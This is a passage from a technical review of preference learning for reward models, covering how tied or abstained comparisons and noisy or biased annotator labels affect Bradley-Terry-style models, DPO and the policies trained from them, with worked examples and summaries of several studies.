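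Both models can reproduce the 40, 20 and 40 answers exactly, but they imply different rewards. The Rao-Kupper model gives a reward difference of 0.49, with $\theta = 2.45$. In this model, the undecided annotators have impressions too weak to report, and 55% of those impressions favour A. Counting them as votes would give A 62% overall. Davidson's model gives a reward difference of 0.69, the same as dropping the ties, with $\nu = 0.71$. The answers to a single pair cannot show which model is right.

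Ties affect the rewards in Davidson's model when many pairs share the same $\nu$. Suppose that on another pair, 20 annotators prefer the first response, 10 prefer the second and 70 are undecided. Dropping the undecided answers gives a reward difference of 0.69 for both pairs. Davidson's model with $\nu = 1$ gives 0.81 for the original pair and 0.40 for the new one, because the extra ties are evidence that the new pair's responses are closer in reward.

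Robotics researchers use the Rao-Kupper formula with an "about equal" button. They replace $\log\theta$ with $\delta$, the minimum perceivable difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta - (R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

If $\delta = 1$ and one movement is better by 1, a person picks it 50% of the time, answers "about equal" 38% of the time and picks the worse one 12% of the time. The "about equal" answer is useful because, as Bıyık (2022) notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a robot gets only a little information from each comparison.

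### Incomparable outputs treated as equal

In all of these models, a tie is most likely when the two rewards are equal, so training on a tie pulls the rewards together. This is appropriate when two responses give the same correct answer in similar words, but not when an annotator marks a tie because they cannot weigh one quality against another.

Suppose three replies answer a legal question. Reply A is complete but cold, reply B is warm but vague, and reply C is as cold as A and leaves out several steps. When 100 annotators compare A with C, 80 prefer A and 20 call a tie. Davidson's model with $\nu = 1$ puts A ahead of C by 4.4. Another 100 annotators find A and B incomparable, and 100 more find C and B incomparable. If the project records these 200 answers as ties, A's lead over C falls to 2.3. The annotators' preference for A over C has not changed, but the model can fit the added ties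 only by moving A and C closer to B.

The four-answer model by Drago and colleagues avoids this. It becomes Davidson's model when there is only one objective and annotators never answer "incomparable". Drago and colleagues also prove that the four answers don't fully determine the scores for each objective. With two objectives, such as speed and safety, a program can recover the scores except for which objective is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores can explain the same answers. The sum of the scores is recoverable in every case, so a project can still train a policy that gives each objective equal weight. The paper illustrates these results in a small simulated grid world, not with human labels.

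### How leaving out ties weakens the learned preference

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculated what happens when annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model but a project makes them choose and then fits the Bradley-Terry model. They assume that annotators guess at random when they would have called a tie. If the true difference is $d$, the project learns

$$\hat d = d + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}}.$$

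The second term always has the opposite sign to $d$, so preferences look weaker than they are. In the running example, the difference falls from 0.49 to 0.41. This formula also applies to ties stored as (0.5, 0.5), because half votes have the same average effect as random guesses.

The order of the responses stays the same, but small differences shrink proportionally more than large ones. With $\theta = 5$, a difference of 1 shrinks to 0.58, while a difference of 4 shrinks to 3.1. This can matter when the policy trains with a penalty for drifting from its starting point, because a small improvement may no longer outweigh the penalty.

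The formula assumes that undecided annotators guess at random. If they lean towards the better response, forced choices weaken the preference less. If they favour the longer response, the error can be much larger and reverse the order.

Liu and colleagues had no human-labelled ties to test their method on. In a simulation with a known reward, the model that allowed for ties estimated reward differences more accurately than the Bradley-Terry model, with an average error 0.021 to 0.035 smaller. The paper doesn't give either model's actual error, so it's unclear how much this improvement matters.

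Liu and colleagues also proposed a correction for existing datasets without ties, which solves the formula for $d$ during training. They applied it with DPO to the Anthropic dataset. For a very small language model, accuracy on test pairs rose from 53% to 60% with $\theta = 5$. They used the same $\theta$ for a larger, 2.8-billion-parameter model. Excluding ties, two language-model judges preferred its responses to those of ordinary DPO in 56% and 54% of cases. If 40% of the judgments had been ties, counting them as half votes would reduce the 56% to about 53%.

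In the last experiment, two language models judged whether the responses in each pair were equally good. Llama 3 labeled 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen2 labeled 3,553. Both rates are very low for a tie model with $\theta = 5$, which predicts ties in 67% of equally good pairs and 19% of pairs whose quality scores differ by 3.

Liu and colleagues then trained models on different mixtures of tied and untied pairs. Their method's advantage over ordinary DPO grew with the share of ties and was largest when every pair was a tie. But a model trained only on ties learns nothing from their method's loss, because the reward difference for every pair is exactly zero at the start of DPO training, which is already the best value for a tie. Their method therefore did better in the all-ties case because ordinary DPO made its model worse by training it to prefer one of two equally good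 responses, not because their own model learned anything from the ties.

### Adding ties to DPO

Chen and colleagues also used ties that no person had labelled. They generated 32 translations of each sentence with a translation model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The translations with the highest and lowest scores formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they trained a model with DPO and, for each prompt, treated as a tie the pair that the model separated least.

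Ordinary DPO needs a winner in every pair, so the translation with the slightly higher score in each tied pair counted as the winner. Adding tied pairs in this form made the translations and summaries worse. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry model in DPO with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model, performance was about as good as with clear pairs alone, and the trained models stayed closer to their starting points.

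The models trained with ties were much better at recognising them. In one comparison on new translations, a model trained only on clear pairs correctly identified 87% of clear pairs but 33% of ties. One trained on both kinds of pair, using the Rao-Kupper model, correctly identified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties.

The model trained only on clear pairs was also overconfident about ties. Its reward differences for tied translations had a standard deviation of 13.2, versus 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 13 means near certainty that one translation is better. A project that drops all ties may therefore get good outputs from a model whose scores for close pairs are unreliable.

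### Whether to ask about hard pairs

In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove that hard decisions can reveal more about a person's values than easy ones. One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $q$ be the probability that the patient is having one. If unnecessary treatment has a loss of $c$ and a missed heart attack has a loss of $1-c$, the doctor should treat whenever $q \geq c$. A doctor whose threshold for treatment is 20% therefore considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

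An observer can estimate $c$ by finding the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. If every case is obvious, a doctor with $c = 0.2$ and one with $c = 0.8$ make the same decisions, so the observer can't tell them apart however many decisions they see. With uncertain cases, the number of decisions the observer needs is inversely proportional to how common cases near $c$ are.

The analysis has no abstentions, and the uncertainty is about facts rather than values, but a similar argument applies to comparisons. An annotator who picks a response that is both more accurate and shorter does not reveal how they weigh accuracy against length. Annotators reveal much more when they choose between responses whose accuracy and length nearly balance, but they are also likely to abstain on these pairs.

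*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is instead designed to avoid pairs that annotators would skip. The method learns a map on which each robot trajectory is a point. It moves two trajectories apart when an annotator clearly prefers one, and closer together when the annotator skips the pair. It then mostly selects pairs whose distance on the map suggests a clear answer. The reward model trains only on the clear answers, so a skip affects it only by changing which pairs are selected later.

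In most of the tests, a program stood in for the annotator and skipped a pair when the true rewards were close. The method had the highest average score in 17 of 18 tests, covering nine robotics tasks at two skip thresholds each. On one task, turning a dial, 76% of its questions got a clear answer, compared with 32% for OPRL, which selects the pairs on which its reward models disagree most.

Mu and colleagues also compared the two methods with human annotators on a simulated walking robot. They trained each method three times, with 100 answers per run.

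| Result with human annotators | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a clear answer | 63% | 53% |
| Clear answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Average reward earned by the policy | 421 | 266 |

Three runs on one task are limited evidence, but the gain in reward is large compared with the variation between runs.

The simulated annotator scored trajectories with a single reward, so no two were incomparable. Real annotators might skip a pair because one robot walks faster and the other stays more upright. The method would then place two very different trajectories close together and generate fewer queries about that trade-off.

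Avoiding hard pairs makes sense when a project drops undecided answers, because each one wastes a question, but less so when the learner can use "undecided" as an answer. Even for Mu and colleagues, choosing only the clearest pairs reduced the success rate on the dial task from 78% to 61%, probably because the questions became too similar.

### Ties in public arenas and datasets

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how visitors to Chatbot Arena write a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names and uses the votes for a public leaderboard. It also chooses which models to pair and changes how often each one appears. The share of ties can therefore rise because the site pairs more evenly matched models, even if visitors judge as before.

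Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, drops ties from the Arena data to estimate how many votes it takes to tell which of two models is better. If $\delta$ is the distance between a model's share of the votes and 50%, a reliable test needs about $2.63/\delta^2$ votes. In the running example, A's share without ties is 67%, so the test needs 95 votes for A or B. Since 40% of annotators are undecided, collecting those votes takes 158 comparisons.

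Lee reports that ties are most common between closely matched models, and that other ways of counting them reduce the margins and increase the number of votes needed. The increase may depend on how that number is calculated. With half votes, A's share in the example is only 60%, and the same formula gives 263 comparisons, which is too many because the formula assumes that every vote goes entirely to one side, and half votes vary less. With the correct variance, half votes also require 158 comparisons. Dropping and splitting ties are then equally good for finding out which response is better, although they give different estimates of how much better it is.

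A tie between two models may also reflect the question more than the models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ties in arena-style comparisons were 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. If both models name the right capital city, a tie is accurate for those responses, and a reward model should give them similar scores. But a leaderboard ranking may be wrong if it counts the tie as evidence that the models are equally capable, because one could be much better at harder questions.

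Some training datasets, such as MultiPref, record ties, while others, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, do not. Developers can also remove close pairs later. Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Llama 3, whose DPO data included only pairs in which annotators had called one response "better" or "significantly better". The developers of Qwen2 had a reward model pick the best and worst of several responses, so close pairs rarely reached the training data.

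A "both are bad" vote needs different treatment from a tie. If a project counts either one as half a vote for each response, two excellent responses and two dangerous ones have the same effect on training. Neither the Bradley-Terry model nor its extensions for ties can represent the difference, because they use only the gap between the two rewards. To use "both are bad" votes, a project would have to train the model to predict whether each response is acceptable as well as which one is better. The project would also need examples of acceptable responses, since a model trained only on "both are bad" votes could fit them by rejecting everything.

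## How label errors pass into the reward model and the policy

Annotators who do pick a response can still give the wrong label because they slip, guess or misread a sentence. The repeated comparisons described earlier implied flip rates of about 20% for chatbot responses and 12% for robot videos in a plain labelling program. Random errors at these rates mostly weaken the preferences the reward model learns, but errors with a common cause can make it score the wrong response higher.

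### Random flips

Suppose an annotator prefers A with probability $p$, and a slip reverses the recorded label with probability $\epsilon$, whatever the two responses are. The label favours A if the annotator preferred A and made no slip, or preferred B and slipped. The probability of a label for A is therefore

$$(1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon\,(1-p) = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,p.$$

The table shows what the Bradley-Terry model learns when $\epsilon = 0.2$.

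| True preference for A | Labels for A | True reward difference | Learned difference | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

If slips reverse fewer than half of the labels, the preferred response still gets most of them, so the reward model learns the correct order. Slips shrink strong preferences proportionally more than weak ones. When they reverse 20% of labels, for example, the preferred response can never get more than 80% of the labels, and the learned reward difference can never exceed 1.39. Guessing on ties instead shrinks small differences most.

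Flips also make the score differences inconsistent. If A leads B by 2.2 and B leads C by 2.2, then A leads C by 4.4. With 20% flips, the labels imply leads of 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34, and no set of scores fits all three. If the project compares the three pairs equally often, the model learns about 0.82 for each of the two steps. If it never compares A with C, the model learns 1.05 for each, so the learned scores depend on which pairs the project compares.

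Weak preferences keep more of their size but become hard to detect. Flips multiply the distance between A's share and 50% by $1-2\epsilon$. The number of labels needed to detect a small distance grows with the inverse of its square, so a project needs roughly $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many labels. By the formula Lee used for Arena votes, detecting a 60% preference takes 263 labels without flips and 731 with 20% flips.

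| Flip rate | Labels for A if the true preference is 90% | Learned difference | Labels needed to detect a weak preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 times |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 times |
| 45% | 54% | 0.16 | 100 times |

A project needs about 50% more labels when the share of flipped labels rises from zero to 10%, and four times as many when it rises from 30% to 40%.

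### Errors that follow a cue

Suppose annotators pick the longer response without reading either one in 20% of comparisons, and judge the rest carefully. When two responses are equally good, the longer one gets 60% of the labels, and the reward model learns to give it a reward bonus of 0.41. When 55% of careful judgments favour the shorter response, the longer one still gets 56% of all labels, so the majority preference reverses.

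More data makes the error look more certain without reducing it, as with the undecided annotators who picked the longer response. When the responses are equally good, the longer one will usually get between 50% and 70% of 100 labels, or between 59% and 61% of 10,000.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a condition under which annotator errors don't change how the reward model ranks responses. If an annotator misjudges the value of every response by a random amount, drawn independently from the same distribution, the learned scores rank responses by their true average value. The distribution must meet a mild requirement, which the normal distribution satisfies. A habit of picking longer text breaks the condition because the errors always favour the same kind of response.

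Errors can also cluster on hard items. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaces the constant $\epsilon$ with a separate rate for each pair, estimated from the length of the responses, how improbable their wording is under the language model, and the gap between their scores. If annotators flip 5% of labels on short responses and 30% on long ones, a true preference of 90% produces a learned reward difference of 1.82 for the short pair and 0.66 for the long pair. A policy trained with a penalty for drifting from its starting model would then improve more on short answers, although people's preferences are equally strong for both.

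Labels preserve the correct order of a pair only if they are flipped less than half the time for that pair, and a low average flip rate doesn't guarantee that. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators with 3 minutes per question accepted 65% of the incorrect outputs from a model trained with RLHF. If most evaluators accept an incorrect output, asking more evaluators of the same kind would strengthen the wrong verdict.

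### Memorized labels

The calculations above assume that the reward model averages over many labels, but most large datasets have one label per pair. The loss on a single label keeps falling as the score gap widens in the recorded direction, so a network flexible enough to treat each pair separately can fit a flipped label as closely as a correct one. Other labels correct the error only if the network has to give similar pairs similar scores.

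*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that ordinary training forces the reward model to fit label errors. If labels for an item are wrong with probability $\rho$, the expected loss is $1-\rho$ times the loss against the correct label plus $\rho$ times the loss against wrong ones. This supports the paper's conclusion only in part. When a label has two possible values and $\rho$ is below half, the model minimizes expected loss by predicting how often the noisy labels favor a response, such as 74% where correct labels would favor it 90% of the time. That prediction still ranks the responses correctly. The ranking goes wrong when the network memorizes individual labels instead of fitting their average.

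Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks first learn general patterns and later fit the errors in individual labels, so the length of training matters. Correct labels can also cause problems. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the loss on the pairs with the strongest preferences quickly fell to zero, and the model learned surface patterns in the text.

The same paper found that the 20% of pairs with the lowest measured preference strength made the reward model worse. Reversing the labels on these pairs improved performance on validation data. This should happen only if more than half of the labels were wrong by the standard of the validation data, so the errors seem to have been concentrated in these pairs.

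*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates label noise with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 39% of the Anthropic dataset. Hard or divisive pairs can also produce such conflicts, so these figures are poor estimates of the flip rate.

### Pooling people who want different things

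Suppose 60% of annotators each prefer A to B with probability 0.8, and the other 40% each prefer A with probability 0.08. The pooled labels favour A by 51% to 49%. The log-odds, which the Bradley-Terry model treats as reward differences, are 1.39 for the first group and −2.44 for the second. Their average, weighted by group size, is −0.15, which favours B.

No labels in this example are wrong, so correcting for flipped labels would not change the result. Pooling the labels gives too little weight to the second group's stronger preference, because a 92% preference adds only slightly more to the vote than an 80% one. Averaging the log-odds is also open to dispute, since the second group may just be more careful.

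Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what a reward model learns from pooled labels when its input leaves out something that affects them, such as who the annotator is. They call such missing information *hidden context*. They prove that, if annotators compare all pairs of options equally often, the learned scores rank the options by *Borda count*. An option's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot.

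When the loss is at its minimum, the model's predicted total of wins for each option equals that option's actual total in the data. An option with a higher score also has a higher predicted total, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by actual wins.

Suppose three of five annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
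|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers A to both B and C, but the reward model scores B about 0.3 higher than A. If C had not been included, A would have come first. Scoring B highest isn't necessarily bad, because nobody ranks it last. But the policy would learn to prefer A or B depending on whether C was in the dataset.

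The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie about their preferences. If the three who prefer A falsely ranked B last, B's total would fall to 0.8 and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that each annotator in effect contributes an option's percentile among all the options, not how much the option is worth to that annotator. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 point to the others, for whom it is an inconvenience. Mentioning the grant gains 1.2 points per user on average, but 80% of the labels are against it.

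The gap between average value and Borda count is easy to calculate in one of the paper's simulations. Each option is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone values an option at its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the population values it at double its number and the rest value it at zero, so its average value is still its number. The option at 1.0 therefore has the highest average value, but its Borda count is only 0.55, the same as that of the option at 0.45. The option at 0.79 has a Borda count of 0.89. The scores learned in the simulation closely followed the Borda count.

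Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average values from choices alone, even with unlimited comparisons. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* therefore uses response times as well.

The researchers also tested pooling on the Anthropic dataset. For about half of its comparisons, annotators picked the more helpful response, and for the rest they picked the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each part separately and on both together. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

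| Labels used in training | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model could not distinguish between labels made under different instructions. It would have rewarded a policy for the harmful answer on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts, even if every annotator had followed the instructions perfectly. The researchers did not train policies on these rewards, so the table shows what training would encourage, not what a chatbot would do.

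### How the policy finds the errors

Training moves a policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so the highest-scoring outputs are overrated more than most.

Suppose the true quality of responses has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors are independent of quality and also have a standard deviation of 1. A system generates 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that response scores 3.5 points above the mean, but its true quality is 1.8 points above the mean. With a perfect reward model, it would be 2.5 points above. With 10,000 responses, the gap between the score and the true quality grows from 1.8 points to 2.7.

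True quality still improves in this example because the errors share no pattern that the policy could learn. Errors tied to a cue, such as length, are more dangerous. If the reward model overrates length, it gives every long response the same undeserved bonus, and reinforcement learning can teach the policy to write longer answers to every prompt. It can also push length far beyond the range the annotators compared, to where extra words make answers worse but still raise the score.

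Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the number of labels limits this process. They build on a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues, in which the true reward first rose as the policy moved away from its starting model and then fell. In their theoretical model, the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

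where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, $K$ measures how far the policy has moved, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of all responses relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm means that data helps slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by roughly 40%. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

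The same limit applies whether the labels are perfect or contain Bradley-Terry noise. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some policy achieves a gain of the same general form, but with noisy labels the guaranteed gain depends on how large the noise is relative to $\sigma$.

Random label flips affect the policy even when the reward model ranks everything correctly, because they shrink the reward differences relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose DPO starts from a model that finds A and B equally likely, with $\beta = 0.5$ and a true preference of 90% for A. With clean labels, the ideal policy makes A 81 times as likely as B. With 20% flips it makes A about 8 times as likely, and with 30% flips about 4 times. A developer could lower $\beta$ to compensate, but this would also make the policy respond more strongly to every error, and it would not restore the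 proportions between strong and weak preferences.

Reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies that perform differently. In an experiment with simulated robots and synthetic labels, *ResponseRank* compared its reward models with ordinary Bradley-Terry models at several noise levels. Its models were only slightly more accurate at picking the better clip, generally within the margin of error, but the policies trained on them performed better. The researchers suspect that the scores themselves were more useful as a reward.

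### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues found that label error rates of 5% to 10% did little harm in most Atari games but a lot in one. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, turned such tests into a standard benchmark for robotics. They wrote programs that imitate imperfect annotators and used them to train policies on four simulated tasks: two in which a robot walks, and two in which a robot arm either presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole.

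The "mistake" annotator from the first section reverses 10% of labels here. The "skip" and "equal" annotators use a threshold of 10% of the current policy's average total reward over the length of a clip. A "stochastic" annotator follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and a short-sighted one gives each step of a clip 10% less weight than the step after it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about two-thirds of the weight.

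Lee and colleagues trained two algorithms ten times with each annotator and divided the resulting reward by the reward that reinforcement learning achieved when trained on the true reward. Both algorithms learned fairly well from correct labels, ties and skips, but often did poorly with the mistaken and stochastic annotators. The paper reports the sizes of these effects only in charts.

On Quadruped, a four-legged robot task and one of the harder ones, labels with ties or skips worked better than labels from a perfect annotator. The perfect annotator always picks the clip with more reward, however small the difference, so the reward model may learn a large reward gap between two nearly identical clips.

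Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran a similar test on text in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained a language model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to reply helpfully in conversations. A reward model with 11 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses, and they used its labels as the true preferences. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels before training with DPO. They measured the win rate, which is the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's response above the starting model's.

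According to the abstract, 10 more points of noise can cut the win rate by 30 points. Xu and colleagues repeat this figure without saying when it applies. In the results, 10 more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points only when it was above 40%. At 45% noise, the trained model still beat the starting model on more than half of the prompts. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it did slightly worse than the starting model.

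The steep fall at the end is expected if labels flip at random. A project then needs 25 times as many labels at 40% noise as it would with clean labels, and at 50% no number is enough. The warning still matters in practice, because Gao and colleagues estimate the noise in existing preference data at 20% to 40%.

They tried random flips, Bradley-Terry choices, and random errors added to the score of each response. All three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same error rate, so they conclude that the rate matters rather than the type. But none of the three is biased toward a particular kind of response, so the finding does not extend to annotators who pick the longer answer.

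Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found that reward models can tolerate many label errors. They flipped labels in four public datasets and trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on each. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy on held-out comparisons. They call the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

Those percentages understate the loss, because random guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing retains 71% of it. A model that retains 90% has an accuracy of 63% and has lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. One that retains 79% has lost nearly three-quarters of that advantage.

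Shen and colleagues also found that the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as they flipped more labels, consistent with the formula for random flips. On one dataset, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual results) from 0.183 to 0.086. The model trained on the original labels had been overconfident, and the flips made the predictions less extreme. The lower error doesn't mean the model had learned more, since a model that always predicts 50% can have no calibration error.

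Newer tests also indicate that reward models can learn from very noisy labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on HelpSteer2 after replacing some labels with random ones.

| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Random labels are often right by chance. If the labels had only two values, replacing half of them with random ones would reverse about a quarter, so the middle row is closer to a flip rate of 25% than 50%. The researchers also shifted labels systematically, and accuracy on RM-Bench stayed between 64.7% and 67.3%. This result is not evidence that errors tied to a cue such as length are harmless, because a shift that treats all pairs alike gives the model no such cue to learn.

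Aouad and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and trained much smaller reward models on the labels. They then used the small models to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and took the large model's score for each pick as the true reward. In one version, they drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of them contradicted the large model's order. The true reward still grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 95% of the variation with noisy labels and 99% with clean ones.

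These percentages describe the shape of the curve, not its height, so they don't show how much the noise reduced the reward. The noise was also of the most benign kind, because it fell mostly on pairs with nearly equal rewards, where a wrong label does little damage, and exactly matched the assumption behind the training loss. Flipping 33.6% of labels at random instead would have made a 99% preference look like a 66% preference.

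### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the difference between these results comes from what each study measured. Shen and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy, which depends only on which response has the higher score. Random label flips preserve that order if there are enough labels. Gao and colleagues and *B-Pref* measured what a policy achieved, which also depends on how far apart the scores are. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) uses an even stricter measure, the gap between the trained policy's average reward and that of the best possible policy. This gap can widen while the reward model's accuracy stays the same.

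The effect of flipping labels also depends on how many were already wrong. Gao and colleagues treated their large reward model's labels as correct, so their flip rate is also their error rate. Shen and colleagues flipped labels in data that already contained errors. If 20% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 30% at random makes the total 38%, not 50%, because some flips correct wrong labels. The probabilities for the Anthropic dataset moved towards 0.5 faster than those for most of the others, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that it had more errors to begin with.

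Errors in test labels also make a good reward model look worse. If 20% of the test labels are flipped, even a model that always picks the truly preferred response scores 80%. This can make noise in the training labels seem less harmful than it is, because a model whose true accuracy falls from 90% to 80% would drop only from 74% to 68% on such a test.

The most important difference between label errors may be whether they depend on the content of the outputs, but these experiments hardly tested this. Nearly all the errors were unrelated to content, apart from those of the short-sighted annotator in *B-Pref*. Real annotators who are tired or hurried may make errors that favour length or confident wording. A direct test would corrupt the same number of labels in two ways, once at random and once always in favour of the longer response, and train a policy on each set. Accuracy on ordinary pairs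 might differ little, but the policies' answers could differ a lot in length.

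## Methods for learning from unreliable labels

Methods for handling wrong labels differ mainly in what they require beforehand. A majority vote requires only several labels per pair. Correcting the loss requires the labels' error rate, weighting annotators requires a record of who gave each label, and filtering requires a reward model that is already accurate enough to detect wrong labels.

### Majority votes

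Suppose three annotators each pick the better of two responses 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$, so the majority is right 78% of the time. A majority vote is right 84% of the time with five annotators and 90% with nine.

The improvement comes entirely from unanimous votes, which are right 93% of the time. A two-to-one majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single annotator, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave one. A project that stores only the winner can't tell these two cases apart. Asking a third person only when the first two disagree produces the same majorities with an average of 2.4 labels per pair.

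Extra votes don't remove errors that annotators share. Suppose that on 20% of pairs the worse response contains a plausible false claim that fools everyone, and that annotators are right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each annotator is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority of three is right on 77% of pairs and a majority of five on 79%, but adding more annotators can't raise accuracy above 80%.

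The same money could instead buy labels for new pairs. With 3,000 labels, a project can label 1,000 pairs three times or 3,000 pairs once. Suppose the reward model has to detect a weak tendency across many pairs, such as a slight preference for responses that cite a source. The number of labels it needs grows with $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$, as in the previous section. By that measure, the 3,000 single labels are equivalent to 480 error-free ones, and the 1,000 majority votes to only 323. New pairs also cover more kinds of prompt.

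Collecting several labels per pair makes more sense when pairs cost much more to produce than to label, or when the labels are for a test set, where every wrong label makes a good reward model look worse. It also lets researchers see where people disagree, which they can't do with one label per pair.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items likely to split opinion and fewer to items with a strong consensus. Its models predicted from the items alone how much people's ratings would vary, and the predictions had a moderate positive correlation with the actual variation. However, the models often underestimated disagreement on items where annotators took opposite sides, so a project that relied on such predictions would tend to miss the items that most need extra labels.

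### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which equals a flip rate of 5% because half of random answers are right by chance. They reasoned that people have a constant chance of error however large the difference in reward, whereas under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model errors are likely on close pairs but very unlikely on obvious ones.

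If $P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded label and $\epsilon$ is the flip rate, the corrected probability is

$$\tilde P = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon(1-P),$$

and training minimises $-\log \tilde P$. Suppose the reward model scores A above B by 5, and the annotator picks B. The ordinary loss narrows the gap with a strength of 0.99. With a flip rate of 5%, the corrected loss narrows it with a strength of only 0.11, because the label is probably a slip.

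*Label smoothing* is another common correction. Let $\ell_{\text{rec}}$ be the ordinary loss on the recorded label and $\ell_{\text{rev}}$ the loss on the reversed one. The smoothed loss is

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\ell_{\text{rec}} + \epsilon\,\ell_{\text{rev}}.$$

Label smoothing in DPO is called conservative DPO. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) derives it as an upper bound on the corrected loss above. Smoothing stops a network from becoming certain about any single label. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the loss on one label is lowest when the gap is 1.39, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

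Smoothing doesn't undo the effect of flips on average, though. If annotators prefer A 90% of the time and slips reverse 20% of labels, 74% of labels favour A. Smoothing moves this share further towards 50%, to 64%. The learned difference is then 0.59, compared with 1.05 without smoothing and a true difference of 2.20.

*Provably Robust DPO* removes this bias by subtracting the reversed loss instead of adding it:

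$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell_{\text{rec}} - \epsilon\,\ell_{\text{rev}}}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

To see why this works, suppose the correct label is A, and let $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ be the ordinary losses for the two labels. The program records A with probability $1-\epsilon$ and B with probability $\epsilon$, so the average loss is

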